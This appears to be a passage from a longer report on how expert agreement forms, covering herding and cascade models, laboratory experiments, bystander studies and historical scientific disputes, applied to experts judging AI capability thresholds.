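Suppose the first expert says yes and the second has a negative signal. The two signals cancel, so she puts the chance of a crossing at 50%. If she says no, her expected standing is the average of 60% and 7%, or 33%. If she says yes, it is the average of 66% and 33%, or about 50%. She would have to be about 69% sure that the first expert was wrong before an honest no gave her the higher expected standing. An audience that understands this will ignore her yes, so her standing will stay at 50%, which is still better than the 33% she expects from saying no.

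Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding for reputation required good experts' signals to be correlated in this way. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that correlation is necessary only in special cases. Suppose all the signals are independent and the prior chance of a crossing is 55%. An expert with a negative signal who has heard one yes is back at 55%, so yes is the answer more likely to make her look good, and she gives it. The result is the same as in a cascade, although she now cares about her audience's opinion instead of the truth. Correlated signals would give her a second motive, to share the blame.

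The incentive to agree can reverse when experts know something about their own ability. In the example with correlated signals, suppose the second expert privately has reason to think she is at least two-thirds likely to be good. She gains by contradicting the first expert if the audience understands that only confident experts do so. Less able experts then have a reason to imitate her, and some will disagree without good grounds. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding". So a lone warning about an AI system may come from an expert who has strong evidence or from one who wants to appear to have it.

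Warning can also be the safer choice for an expert's reputation. The model assumes that the audience always learns the truth eventually, but a dangerous ability may become obvious only when someone misuses it. An expert who wrongly said the system lacked the ability could then share the blame for a disaster, while one who wrongly said it had the ability may never be clearly refuted. If experts expect audiences to judge them this way, they may herd towards warning.

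AI companies have commercial reasons both to understate and to overstate the dangers of their models. Finding that a model has crossed a threshold can bring costly safeguards and a delayed release, so the developer has a reason to find that it has not. But a warning about a model's dangers also advertises its power to customers and investors, and it may support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) argued that potential business revenue motivates some of the people who issue public warnings about AI. These motives need not cancel out, because a company loses little by warning about future models but may lose a great deal by admitting that its current model has crossed a threshold. The admission is therefore better evidence of danger than the warning.

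### A crowd of 100

Some experts would speak if enough others spoke first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much a group's behavior can depend on exactly how many others each person needs to see act first. He called this number a person's threshold, but "joining number" avoids confusion with capability thresholds.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person's joining number is how many others must be rioting before that person joins, and the numbers run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with joining number 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with joining number 1, those two bring in the next, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with joining number 1 had a joining number of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter and the riot would end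 there. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's joining number.

More generally, if a share *r* of the group has joined, the share after the next step equals the share of people whose joining numbers are at or below *r*. The process stops when the two shares are equal. Small changes matter in less artificial groups too. Suppose the joining numbers of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Only about four people ever join if the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone does if it is 13.

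If these were 100 experts deciding whether to say publicly that a system had crossed a threshold, the number who spoke would reveal little about what the group believed. But the example exaggerates how much depends on one person. When Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people occasionally depart from their joining numbers, in one version about 3% of the time on average, most of the unpredictability disappeared, and more so in larger groups. They also describe a group in which everyone has a joining number of 1. All of its members are eager to act, but each waits for someone else to go first, so nothing happens until someone acts out of turn.

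In work published between 1989 and 1995, the economist Timur Kuran explained why nobody can tell what the members of such a group really think. People who privately oppose a government may praise it in public when honesty would hurt them more than pretending. Kuran called this preference falsification. Each person who pretends makes opposition look rarer and honesty riskier for everyone else, so even the government's opponents can't tell how close it is to falling. A minor event may then lead a few people to oppose the government openly, and others follow as the risk falls. Macy and Evtushenko list this among scholars' explanations for the unexpected revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

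The comparison with AI experts is limited because they face milder penalties than dissidents do and, as Grace notes, some people have already staked their reputations on AI being dangerous. AI therefore has plenty of people with a joining number of 0. If public agreement stalls, it is more likely to stall among cautious experts who would speak only after several respected colleagues had.

### What would trigger rapid agreement

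These theories suggest three triggers for sudden agreement, and each would work differently in a cascade.

A public event can end a silence if everyone knows that the others have seen it. University of Illinois course slides illustrate this with an example from a 1999 paper by Michael Chwe. Four people will each act only if at least three of them act. They are linked in a square, so each knows of three people willing on these terms, herself and her two neighbours, but knows nothing about the person opposite. If that person were unwilling, each neighbour would see one willing person and one unwilling one, would know nothing about the fourth, and would not risk acting. Because no one can rule this out, no one acts. If the links instead let three of them know about one another, those three act.

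In a cascade, experts respond to the evidence in a new test result, so sending it to each expert privately would work about as well as publishing it. Silent experts who each received it privately could stay silent, because none would know that the others had seen it. But they might respond to an event that contained no new evidence about the system, such as the publication of an anonymous poll of their opinions.

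Public events also let people change their minds with less damage to their reputations. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who delay abandoning bad projects because doing so would make them look less able. In the model, when a shock forces a few managers to abandon their projects regardless of ability, many others do the same, including some whom the shock did not affect. Even a tiny shock can set off a wave of closures, and managers who expect a shock have a further reason to wait. Experts who had publicly dismissed a danger might likewise wait for a surprising event and then revise their views together, each citing the event as the reason.

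The second trigger is a respected early defector. In a cascade, a defector changes minds only if listeners think she has strong evidence. If experts are hiding their views, she can also encourage others to speak, even if they already knew her evidence, because the next speaker will not be alone. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, people are more likely to herd behind a first speaker with a better reputation. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that highly regarded people are less likely to follow the herd, because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a mistake, though they also have more reputation to lose. In Granovetter's model, by contrast, the decisive person may be an obscure one who happens to fill a gap in the sequence.

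The third trigger is that speaking becomes less risky, for example because a company lets its staff publish dissenting opinions or a regulator protects people who report concerns. This trigger separates the theories most clearly. In the simplest cascade model it changes nothing, because everyone already says what they believe. If experts have instead been hiding their beliefs, they would begin to speak even though the evidence about the system had not changed.

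An anonymous survey taken before any sudden agreement could distinguish silent experts from experts in a cascade, because only the silent experts would answer differently in private than in public. Kuran observed that after a revolution, many former supporters of the old regime claim to have opposed it all along. Experts who changed their minds in the disputes of 2026 may similarly remember being convinced earlier than they were, so private answers recorded beforehand are better evidence than later recollections.

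## Laboratory experiments on copying and group judgment

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what evidence each participant gets, so she knows who copied others, who followed their own evidence, and who made a mistake. Outsiders who watch experts agree cannot see what evidence each expert had.

### Cascades with coloured balls

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the cascade model into a game for 72 students, who played in groups of six. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held the reverse. The experimenters picked one at random without saying which. Each student in turn privately drew a ball, put it back and announced a guess about the urn. The ball's color indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time, and a correct guess earned $2.

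Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. In some of them, students settled on the wrong answer because the first students happened to draw misleading balls.

The students copied less reliably than the theory predicts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues found that students whose ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than 25% of the time. Nearly 5% of those whose ball agreed with the cascade also went against it, which makes sense only as a mistake.

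Six players are too few to show what happens after a cascade breaks, so Goeree and colleagues ran the game with 20 and 40 players and signals that were right 56% or 67% of the time. Once a cascade formed, it should have lasted to the end, but this happened in only 25 of 322 sequences. In the rest, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, on average between three and eight times per sequence. The people who broke them held a contrary signal 84% of the time, so a dissenting guess gave later players information.

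Goeree and colleagues call such cascades self-correcting, which is true but makes correction sound more common than it was. When a wrong cascade broke and another followed, the new one was right only a little over 21% of the time. Otherwise the group went back to the same wrong answer. Right cascades turned into wrong ones even less often, less than 6% of the time. Cascades also lasted longer when the evidence was better. In one extra session with signals that were right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 sequences had a cascade that lasted to the end.

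### Trusting one's own signal too much

Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*. Hanson, in *The Wisdom Of Others*, gives the total as 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. Weizsäcker then estimated how often a player's own signal was wrong in each situation. A player who wants to be right should abandon her signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds against it passed 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most players didn't, and according to an earlier version of the paper, they earned 53% of what was possible in those situations, hardly more than they would have earned by tossing a coin.

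That estimate exaggerated players' bias towards their own signals, which is small. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, noticed that it was based on how often signals happened to be right in the laboratory, although players knew only how accurate signals were supposed to be. Using the true accuracies and nearly the same data, they found that players went against their own signals when the odds in favour of doing so reached about 1.6 to 1. Players followed others 60% of the time when they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and earned 87% of what was possible. They also cite one experiment with almost 20,000 decisions in which the bias nearly disappeared.

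Even a small lean toward one's own signal changes the cascade prediction. In the earlier example with 70% accurate signals, the third expert hears two yeses and has a negative signal. The odds against her signal are 1.31 to 1. A perfect reasoner says yes, and the cascade begins, but someone who needs odds of 1.6 to 1 to go against her own signal says no, which reveals it. If someone with this lean says yes, the others can tell that her signal was positive. A fourth expert with a negative signal then faces odds of 3.05 to 1 against it, so he copies. The lean delays the cascade by one person and adds one more piece of evidence to it. It makes the third expert a little less likely to be right and everyone after her a little more likely.

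Players in most of these games had no reason to agree except to be right. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, observed substantial cascades when they rewarded players for conforming to other people's reports. People's tendency to favour their own evidence may therefore offer little protection against cascades when their careers depend on agreeing.

### When the best-informed person gives way

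In the cascade model, agreement rests on so little evidence that a well-informed newcomer should ignore it. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) tested whether people do. Seven players guessed in public, with signals that were right 67% of the time. Others watched and guessed in private, some with signals that were right 86% of the time. However long a run of identical public guesses grew, it reflected at most two players' signals, which together gave odds of about 4 to 1 (2 × 2) that the guess was right. A strong signal gave odds of 6 to 1, so the players who had one should always have followed it.

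The average well-informed player joined the majority once the public guesses that disagreed with them outnumbered those that agreed by four or more. These players would have earned more if they had never seen anyone else's guess. Players with poor signals, which were right 57% of the time, made the opposite mistake and followed their own signals when they should have joined the majority.

March and Ziegelmeyer ran further experiments to find the cause. Players with strong signals still deferred to others too easily when they saw other people's actual signals instead of their guesses, so part of the problem was how they combined evidence. This tendency was stronger when the public guesses came from computers that players knew to be reasoning perfectly, and weaker when the guesses came from people, apparently because players doubted that others were reasoning well.

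This result counts against the idea that one modest finding will overturn a mistaken consensus. It is also the closest match here to a dispute about AI, where one person may have seen unpublished test results that a dozen respected colleagues have not. Her colleagues' agreement may look like a dozen findings even though it is based on only two.

### When seeing other people's answers helps

Copying can also improve judgment, even when it adds no evidence. For *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) recruited 606 students at two American universities. In the main version, groups of eight guessed an urn's colour over 20 rounds. Each round, every player drew a new ball that matched the urn's colour 60% of the time. Some groups saw only everyone's balls, while others also saw everyone's earlier guesses.

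Players who saw other players' guesses were right about 5% more often, and their groups agreed more. This happened even though a perfect reasoner would have learned nothing new from the guesses, and seeing them could have caused herding. The gain came mostly when the tally of colours was close. In those cases, players who saw the guesses chose the leading colour 79% of the time, compared with 73% for players who saw only the balls. People make mistakes when they weigh a long, mixed record, and seeing other people's conclusions helped players catch their own mistakes. When the tally was lopsided, players mostly ignored one another's guesses.

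In other groups, each player saw only their own balls and everyone's guesses. These groups did better than people working alone but worse than groups that shared all the balls. When players shared only guesses, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When they shared both balls and guesses, the larger groups were right about 10% more often. *Rational Groupthink* had similarly predicted that, in the long run, extra members add little to a group that exchanges only verdicts.

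Copying does harm when people miss how much earlier opinions overlap. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which people guessed in groups of four, after seeing the guesses of any earlier groups. Someone in the third group who added up all eight earlier guesses would count the first four several times, because the second group had already seen them. Eyster and Rabin's model describes this mistake. To correct for it, players sometimes had to move away from what earlier players had chosen. They rarely did, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else.

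### The smoke-filled room

The urn games test how people learn from one another's choices. The smoke experiment that Yudkowsky cites, from Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), tests whether people will raise an alarm when others are present. According to Lumen Learning, participants filled in questionnaires in a small room while the researchers let in smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. The smoke thickened for up to six minutes.

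| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 18 of 24 people (75%) |
| Three participants | At least one person in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One participant with passive confederates | 1 of 10 participants (10%) |

If each member of a trio had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone (75%), at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The confederates glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the researchers' description of the nine participants who stayed with them, "doggedly working on their questionnaires and waving the fumes away from their faces".

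Participants who didn't report the smoke generally said afterwards that they had thought it was something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. This fits Yudkowsky's reading, in which each person takes the others' calm for a considered opinion. It is also consistent with participants reasoning sensibly, because two people who seem unworried are some evidence that there is no fire, and a participant who didn't know they were actors could reasonably have taken that evidence into account. Nobody recorded what participants believed before they looked around, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they hid their fear or stopped being afraid.

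The presence of others can also discourage people from acting when they cannot see one another. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure. Those who believed that four other people could also hear it were slower to get help than those who thought they alone could. They could not have been reassured by others' calm expressions, and the researchers suggested instead that each felt less responsible. An evaluator who assumes that another laboratory must be checking a worrying result could stay silent for the same reason.

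Later work confirmed the effect but found limits to it. Darley and Teger (1973), in *Do Groups Always Inhibit Individuals' Responses to Potential Emergencies?*, reported that pairs who sat facing each other responded to a nearby crash almost as often as people alone, while pairs who could not see each other's first reaction seldom did. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping overall, but less in dangerous emergencies. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, watched security footage of 219 public disputes in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and more often when more people were present. Someone in a group can therefore act even when many others hold back. The smoke room had at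 most three people in it, and its most extreme result comes from ten participants and actors.

### Two experiments on numerical estimates

Averaging many people's forecasts or probability estimates often gives a good answer because their errors partly cancel. Researchers disagree about what happens to the average once people see one another's estimates.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many crimes of a certain kind had occurred. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's figures and some saw nothing. When students saw the average or the individual figures, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident,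 but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) ran a larger online study with 1,360 people in groups of 40. In the decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise their own answer twice. The range of answers narrowed here too, but the group's average moved closer to the truth.

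When people move their guesses towards the group's average, their guesses get closer together, but the average may or may not become more accurate. Suppose the true figure is 100 and four people guess 60, 110, 150 and 200. Their average is 130. If everyone moves halfway to it, they reach 95, 120, 140 and 165. The spread has halved, and the average is still 130. If instead the person who guessed 110 stays put, the one who guessed 200 moves all the way to 130, and the other two move halfway, the average falls to about 119. Becker and colleagues found that people whose first guesses were more accurate tended to revise less, so they pulled the others towards them.

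Network shape cannot fully explain the different results, because no one in the Zurich groups had a privileged position either. With only a dozen groups, Lorenz and colleagues could easily have missed a modest improvement. They also judged each group by its geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few enormous guesses. Becker and colleagues used the ordinary average, which has more room to improve when the people with the most extreme guesses move closer to the rest. Individuals can also benefit from an exchange that does not improve the group's estimate. In the example, the average person's error falls from 50 to 32.5 when everyone moves halfway, even though the group gains nothing.

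Position did matter in other groups that Becker and colleagues set up, where everyone saw the same central person's answer. The group's average drifted towards that person's first guess, whether or not it was good. A field that follows one famous laboratory resembles these groups. Even a decentralised field gains only if its better-informed members are more stubborn than the rest, and March and Ziegelmeyer's well-informed players gave way.

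### From students to specialists

Most of these participants were students with only a few dollars at stake. Professionals may do somewhat better. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) had traders from the Chicago Board of Trade play the urn game. The traders judged the quality of other people's choices better than students did and fell into fewer wrong cascades.

A greater difference is that urn players know how reliable their evidence is. The experimenter tells them that a drawn ball indicates the correct urn two times in three, and nobody disputes it. Specialists deciding whether an AI system has crossed a threshold often disagree about how reliable the evidence is. One thinks a test result strongly suggests a dangerous ability, while another thinks the test is saturated and the result worthless. A specialist who disagrees with the majority might be giving her own evidence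 too much weight, or she might be the only one who has understood the test. Experimenters could distinguish these cases in the urn games only because they had set the reliability of the evidence themselves.

The players could also exchange only guesses, balls or numbers, not reasons, so the experiments don't show whether argument would have kept well-informed players from giving way. Specialists who argue for months have time to rerun a test and find its flaws. But they also have time to take public positions that they then have to defend, unlike anonymous students in a one-hour session.

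The experiments are most useful for showing how group judgment goes wrong. Wrong cascades, excessive deference and double counting all appeared among strangers with no reputation to protect. But a game lasting minutes cannot measure how often specialists make these errors or how many months they take to recover.

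## Scientific discoveries accepted late, quickly or wrongly

Historians can follow a dispute among specialists over decades and look up what each side knew at the time. They can find when specialists agreed more easily than when the evidence became sufficient, because scientists cite the work they build on in print.

### Dating agreement from citations

Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, used citations to date when scientists came to agree, without asking any expert to judge it. They collected the papers on a question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and treated each citation as a link between two papers. While scientists disagree, their papers tend to form camps that mostly cite their own side. As scientists come to agree, the network becomes less clearly divided into camps.

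Researchers usually measure such camps by their modularity, the share of links that fall inside camps minus the share expected by chance. With two equal camps, half the links would fall inside them by chance. If 90 of 100 citations stay within a camp, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If only 55 do, it is 0.05, and the camps have almost disappeared.

Shwed and Bearman tried this first on questions that scientists had already settled, such as whether coffee causes cancer (it does not), and then on open ones, such as whether mobile phones cause cancer. *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, their later reply to critics, described three patterns. Climate researchers kept settling questions and moving on to new ones. Smoking researchers in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions. The literature on vaccines and autism stayed flat because researchers were answering irrelevant criticism from outside science.

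The critics had objected that the method counts a citation that attacks a paper the same as one that supports it. Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that it generally rose in two journals of HIV/AIDS research between 1988 and 2008, as research communities grew apart, and fell sharply when the journals began labelling articles by discipline. A field dividing into specialties can therefore look like one in dispute. Even a perfect version of the method would show only when scientists stopped arguing, which may be before they had reason to stop or long after.

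### Whether the old have to die first

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, acceptance should take about as long as a career.

Researchers who have tested Planck's claim that new theories win acceptance only as their opponents die have mostly found evidence against it. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) studied when British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among the large majority who had accepted it by 1869, age made no difference to how soon they did. The few who still rejected it were almost ten years older on average. Planck's own experience also fits his claim poorly, since his early work on heat seems to have won general acceptance about ten years after he first sought recognition for it.

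Peter Messeri (1988) found the reverse of Planck's pattern among 96 North American earth scientists deciding whether to accept that the Earth's crust moves sideways. Those who had accepted it by 1963, when most colleagues still thought the idea absurd, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists took the lead only after opinion began to turn in 1966. This fits the prediction that people with strong reputations are less likely to go along with the majority.

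Planck may still have been right about smaller changes than revolutions. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose eminent scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase among non-collaborators was about 38% for papers in the most-cited 1%, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on literature from outside it.

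Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists had used money or editorial power to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge them. After a star died, fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's close collaborators sat on grant panels and editorial boards. The study counted papers and grants, not opinions, so it doesn't show that anyone held a false belief for longer. But it suggests that a dominant figure can reduce the number of people independently studying a question, and a field with fewer of them will take longer to notice its mistakes.

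Age may also affect who tries new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* searched the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 and found that younger researchers more often built on recent ideas, especially when they worked with an experienced senior author.

### Measurements that follow one another

Physicists publish numbers with error margins, so anyone can later check whether they agreed with one another more closely than they should have. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) made this check for quantities such as the speed of light. Overcoming Bias summarises some of its figures. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside ranges that should have contained 98% of them. In seven other sets of estimates, the share outside varied from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

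The speed of light is the best-documented case. In 1935, a team completing an experiment begun by Albert Michelson published a value of 299,774 kilometres per second, give or take 6, from almost 3,000 observations. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) recounts that other experimenters using different methods then got 299,771, 299,771 again and 299,776, and that in 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the results and recommended 299,776, give or take 4. The true figure is about 299,792.5, which is higher than Birge's value by about four times his margin of error.

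In 1957, Birge looked back at eight results that six investigators had obtained using four methods. He noted that the results had agreed with one another twice as well as their stated errors implied. Yet they were all wrong in the same direction by about the same amount, which should not happen with four unrelated methods. He concluded that an experimenter who gets an odd result looks for faults in the apparatus and "continues to search until he gets a result close to the accepted value".

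Suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 0 and the true value is 20. A new apparatus has three hidden faults, which add 30, add 15 and subtract 20, so it first reads 45. The experimenter finds the first fault, and the reading falls to 15. She finds the second, and it falls to 0. The result now matches everyone else's and she publishes it. If she had gone on to find the third fault, she would have got 20. Every correction she made was right, and her only mistake was deciding when to stop by looking at the answer. (Physicists now often hide the answer from themselves until they have finished their corrections.)

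Engineers with no stake in the accepted speed of light exposed the error in the clustered measurements. In the Second World War, British crews located their bombers by timing radar signals, and the distances came out wrong unless the engineers used a higher speed of light. Carl Aslakson found the same discrepancy after the war while adapting an American radar system for surveying. He checked his equipment and calculations for every other error he could think of, then published a value of 299,792.4 km/s in 1949. Mary Jane Camplair, an analyst at the Army Map Service, had independently arrived at almost the same figure. More precise laboratory measurements soon agreed with them.

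In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) shows that this was not an isolated lapse. He compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and found that physics results agreed more closely when they were published around the same time, while medical results showed no such pattern. Bailey points out that either shared methods or shared expectations could produce this effect. Shared methods cannot easily explain the agreement among speed-of-light measurements, which used different methods, but they may explain many of the other cases.

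The same thing could happen to AI evaluators. A team will look for a bug in its test if a model scores surprisingly high, but probably won't if the score matches the last published one.

### Continental drift

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. He pointed to the fit of their coastlines and to similar fossils and rock formations on both sides of oceans. Geologists debated the idea in the 1920s and most rejected it, with Americans especially hostile. By about 1968 the leading researchers had adopted its successor, plate tectonics, in which the continents ride on large moving plates.

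Two people who know the episode well disagree about whether the delay was justified. Le Pichon (2013), who helped develop plate tectonics after initially opposing it, argues in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* that geologists were right to wait for a better theory. Wegener proposed that continents ploughed through the ocean floor, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected that the floor must be about as strong as the continents, or its own mountains would flatten out. Wegener also claimed to have measured Greenland moving, but this was a measurement error.

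In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes attributes American geologists' rejection of drift to their earlier commitments rather than to the lack of a mechanism. The British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested one, in which heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock below the crust, which carry the continents along. Geologists read and cited him widely, and his explanation is close to the modern one. But American geologists distrusted grand theories that came before the evidence. They also relied on a model of how mountains float, which assumed there were none of the differences in crustal thickness that drift would produce. The model had predicted gravity across the United States very well, so they kept it and rejected drift. To explain matching fossils on separate continents, two of them proposed in 1933 that land bridges had once linked the continents and then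 sunk, though the fossils were the only evidence for the bridges.

Oreskes persuasively explains why Americans were more hostile to continental drift than Europeans, since both had the same evidence. But commitments alone can't explain why opinion changed when it did. Pellegrini (2019) quotes a later passage in which Oreskes says that the arguments "did not gel until the 1960s", when Cold War spending on geophysics produced new evidence.

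That evidence came from the sea floor. In 1960 Harry Hess of Princeton circulated the idea that new floor forms along mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. In 1963 Lawrence Morley in Canada and Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge independently saw how to test it. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses. If the floor spreads, it should therefore carry magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge, with the same pattern on each side. The stripes also show how fast the floor moves. If the field last reversed 800,000 years ago and that boundary now lies 20 kilometres from the ridge, the floor has moved 2.5 centimetres a year.

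Two journals rejected Morley's paper, and nobody yet had a clear set of symmetrical magnetic stripes from a known ridge. By 1966 researchers had found such stripes in data from ships, much of it collected with US Navy money. There would be no reason to expect that symmetry if the sea floor were fixed. According to the physicist James Trefil, earth scientists then changed their minds in less than five years.

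Scientists accepted plate tectonics before anyone had proved it. Le Pichon says that several important observations still seemed to contradict the theory, and that scientists set these aside to explain later. They did not directly measure the plates moving until the 1980s. Maurice Ewing, a leader in the field whose ships had gathered much of the evidence, never accepted the theory. Shortly before he died in 1974, he told Le Pichon that he still hoped each voyage would prove it wrong.

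### Stomach ulcers

In the popular story, doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress for decades because they dogmatically refused to believe that bacteria could live in the stomach. Many versions blame Eddy Palmer, an American specialist who reported in 1954 that he had found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. He had used a stain that does not show the bacteria well, and his result supposedly ended research on them for a generation.

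Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested that story by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed it at any length. The word "acid" or a variant appeared in 145. Researchers had therefore given up on bacteria before Palmer published, and his error could at most have reinforced their view.

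Doctors had some sensible reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their findings. One influential theory traced ulcers to infections in the teeth and tonsils and led surgeons to remove them, with poor results. Meanwhile, an operation that cut the nerve controlling stomach acid did help patients. Radomski and colleagues also show that by the 1940s many doctors thought ulcers had several causes at once, so the choice was not simply between acid and bacteria. Their search was limited to one database and to papers in English, but it removes the best-known historical example for Zollman's claim that widely shared results can mislead a whole field.

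The later events moved faster than popular accounts suggest. In 1984, the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall reported that they had found a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in nearly all the ulcer patients they examined. This did not prove that the bacterium caused the ulcers, because many healthy people carry it and it might simply thrive in damaged tissue. Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer.

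Doctors needed to know whether killing the bacterium stopped ulcers from coming back. In a trial that Marshall's group published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 21% of patients who had cleared the infection and 84% of those who had not. In a 1993 Austrian trial, in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting antibiotics, the rates were 8% and 86%. In February 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. If the evidence became sufficient in 1988, the lag was six years, which harmed patients but was much shorter than a generation.

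### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorine from industrial gases called CFCs could destroy ozone, but they expected a loss of a few per cent over many decades, and nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica.

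Before the announcement, two groups each had part of the evidence without knowing what the other had. The British team had seen low ozone readings for several years but suspected its ageing instrument, so it waited until a replacement gave the same result. NASA had satellite measurements of the whole continent. According to later accounts by NASA scientists, the agency's software flagged the low readings as suspect but did not discard them, contrary to a popular story. In these accounts, the team that examined the readings hesitated because a ground station at the South Pole was mistakenly reporting normal values. Once the British paper appeared, NASA could confirm it quickly from data it already had.

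Scientists took longer to agree on what caused the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, others the solar cycle or a change in air currents. Each explanation predicted different conditions inside the hole, so NASA flew a research aircraft into it from southern Chile in August and September 1987. Ozone fell sharply where the instruments recorded an equally sharp rise in a reactive form of chlorine. An international panel blamed CFCs in March 1988, and within days DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said it would stop making them.

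Governments acted before that panel reported, on a danger they could not rule out. They agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft was still flying and half a year before the experts settled the cause.

### COVID-19 in the air

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through large droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, and through contaminated surfaces. If the virus also floated in indoor air, people would need ventilation and better masks as well as distance.

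Contrary evidence appeared within weeks. After 61 people attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State that March, investigators counted 53 cases, including the singer who had arrived with symptoms. Their report in May still mentioned droplets and close contact as possible routes, but it is hard to see how one person could have infected so many by those routes in two and a half hours. In July, 239 scientists signed or supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Three days after the letter was published, the WHO said it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In late summer, researchers in Florida reported growing live virus from the air of a hospital room.

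The WHO changed its public guidance to include inhaled aerosols on 30 April 2021 and began using the word "airborne" that December. Its departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said in 2022 that it should have acted much earlier.

The delay came partly from a split between experts in different fields. The WHO's advisers were mostly specialists in hospital infection, who had learned that only a few diseases, such as measles and tuberculosis, spread through the air. Many of the letter's signatories were physicists and engineers who studied how particles move. The advisers had respectable arguments, since COVID-19 at first seemed much less contagious than measles and hospitals were short of the masks that an airborne disease would require. But they demanded direct proof of airborne spread while accepting droplet spread on much weaker evidence, largely because it was the established view.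 By the summer of 2020, the evidence probably favoured airborne spread if both routes were judged by the same standard.

### Polywater

Scientists can also agree too soon. In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin condensed water in hair-thin glass tubes and got a liquid denser than water and hard to freeze. Boris Derjaguin, an eminent chemist in Moscow, took up the work, and Western laboratories followed after he spoke in England in 1966. In 1969 an American team published a spectrum of the liquid in *Science*, reported that the spectrum matched no known substance, and proposed that the water molecules had joined into a polymer, which the team called polywater.

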